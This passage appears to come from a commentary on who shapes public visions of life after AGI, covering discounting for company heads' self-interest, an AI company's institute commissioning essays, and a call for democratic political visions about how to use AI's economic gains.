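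The usual reply to the charge of ideology is that a person's motives don't determine whether their claims are true. This reply works for claims that readers can check themselves, such as the product of 80 per cent and 10 per cent in MacAskill's argument. It works less well for claims that readers have to take on trust. If a company head describes what a secret model can do, for example, it is sensible to discount for self-interest. Amodei gives a related reason for having said little about AI's benefits before 2024. He thought it was dangerous to see companies as shaping the world by themselves, or to treat practical goals in almost religious terms.

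Motives can also affect which visions get an audience. Cave works at a university, but the DeepMind Institute published his essay. The institute's three directors are all senior figures at Google or Google DeepMind, and one of them, Shane Legg, is managing editor (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). The institute says its essays shouldn't be read as Google's official view, and there is no sign that anyone told Cave what to write. But an editor at an AI company is less likely to commission an essay on why nobody should build AGI, so the collection would underrepresent that view even if every contributor were honest.

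Another reader of Forethought's newsletter is concerned that most visions of life after AGI, good or bad, come from the heads of the leading companies. More visions from other people would remedy that. James Hughes (2026), in *Technoprogressivism as 21st-Century Social Democracy*, shares much of the critics' hostility to technology's elites but complains that the democratic left is stuck in the twentieth century and "desperately needs a bold, forward-looking political vision". Voters who know only what they want to prevent can block a data centre or ban a product, but they can't tell a government whether to spend the gains from AI on shorter working hours, larger pensions or medical research. If voters don't choose how to use those gains, the companies and their investors will decide for them.
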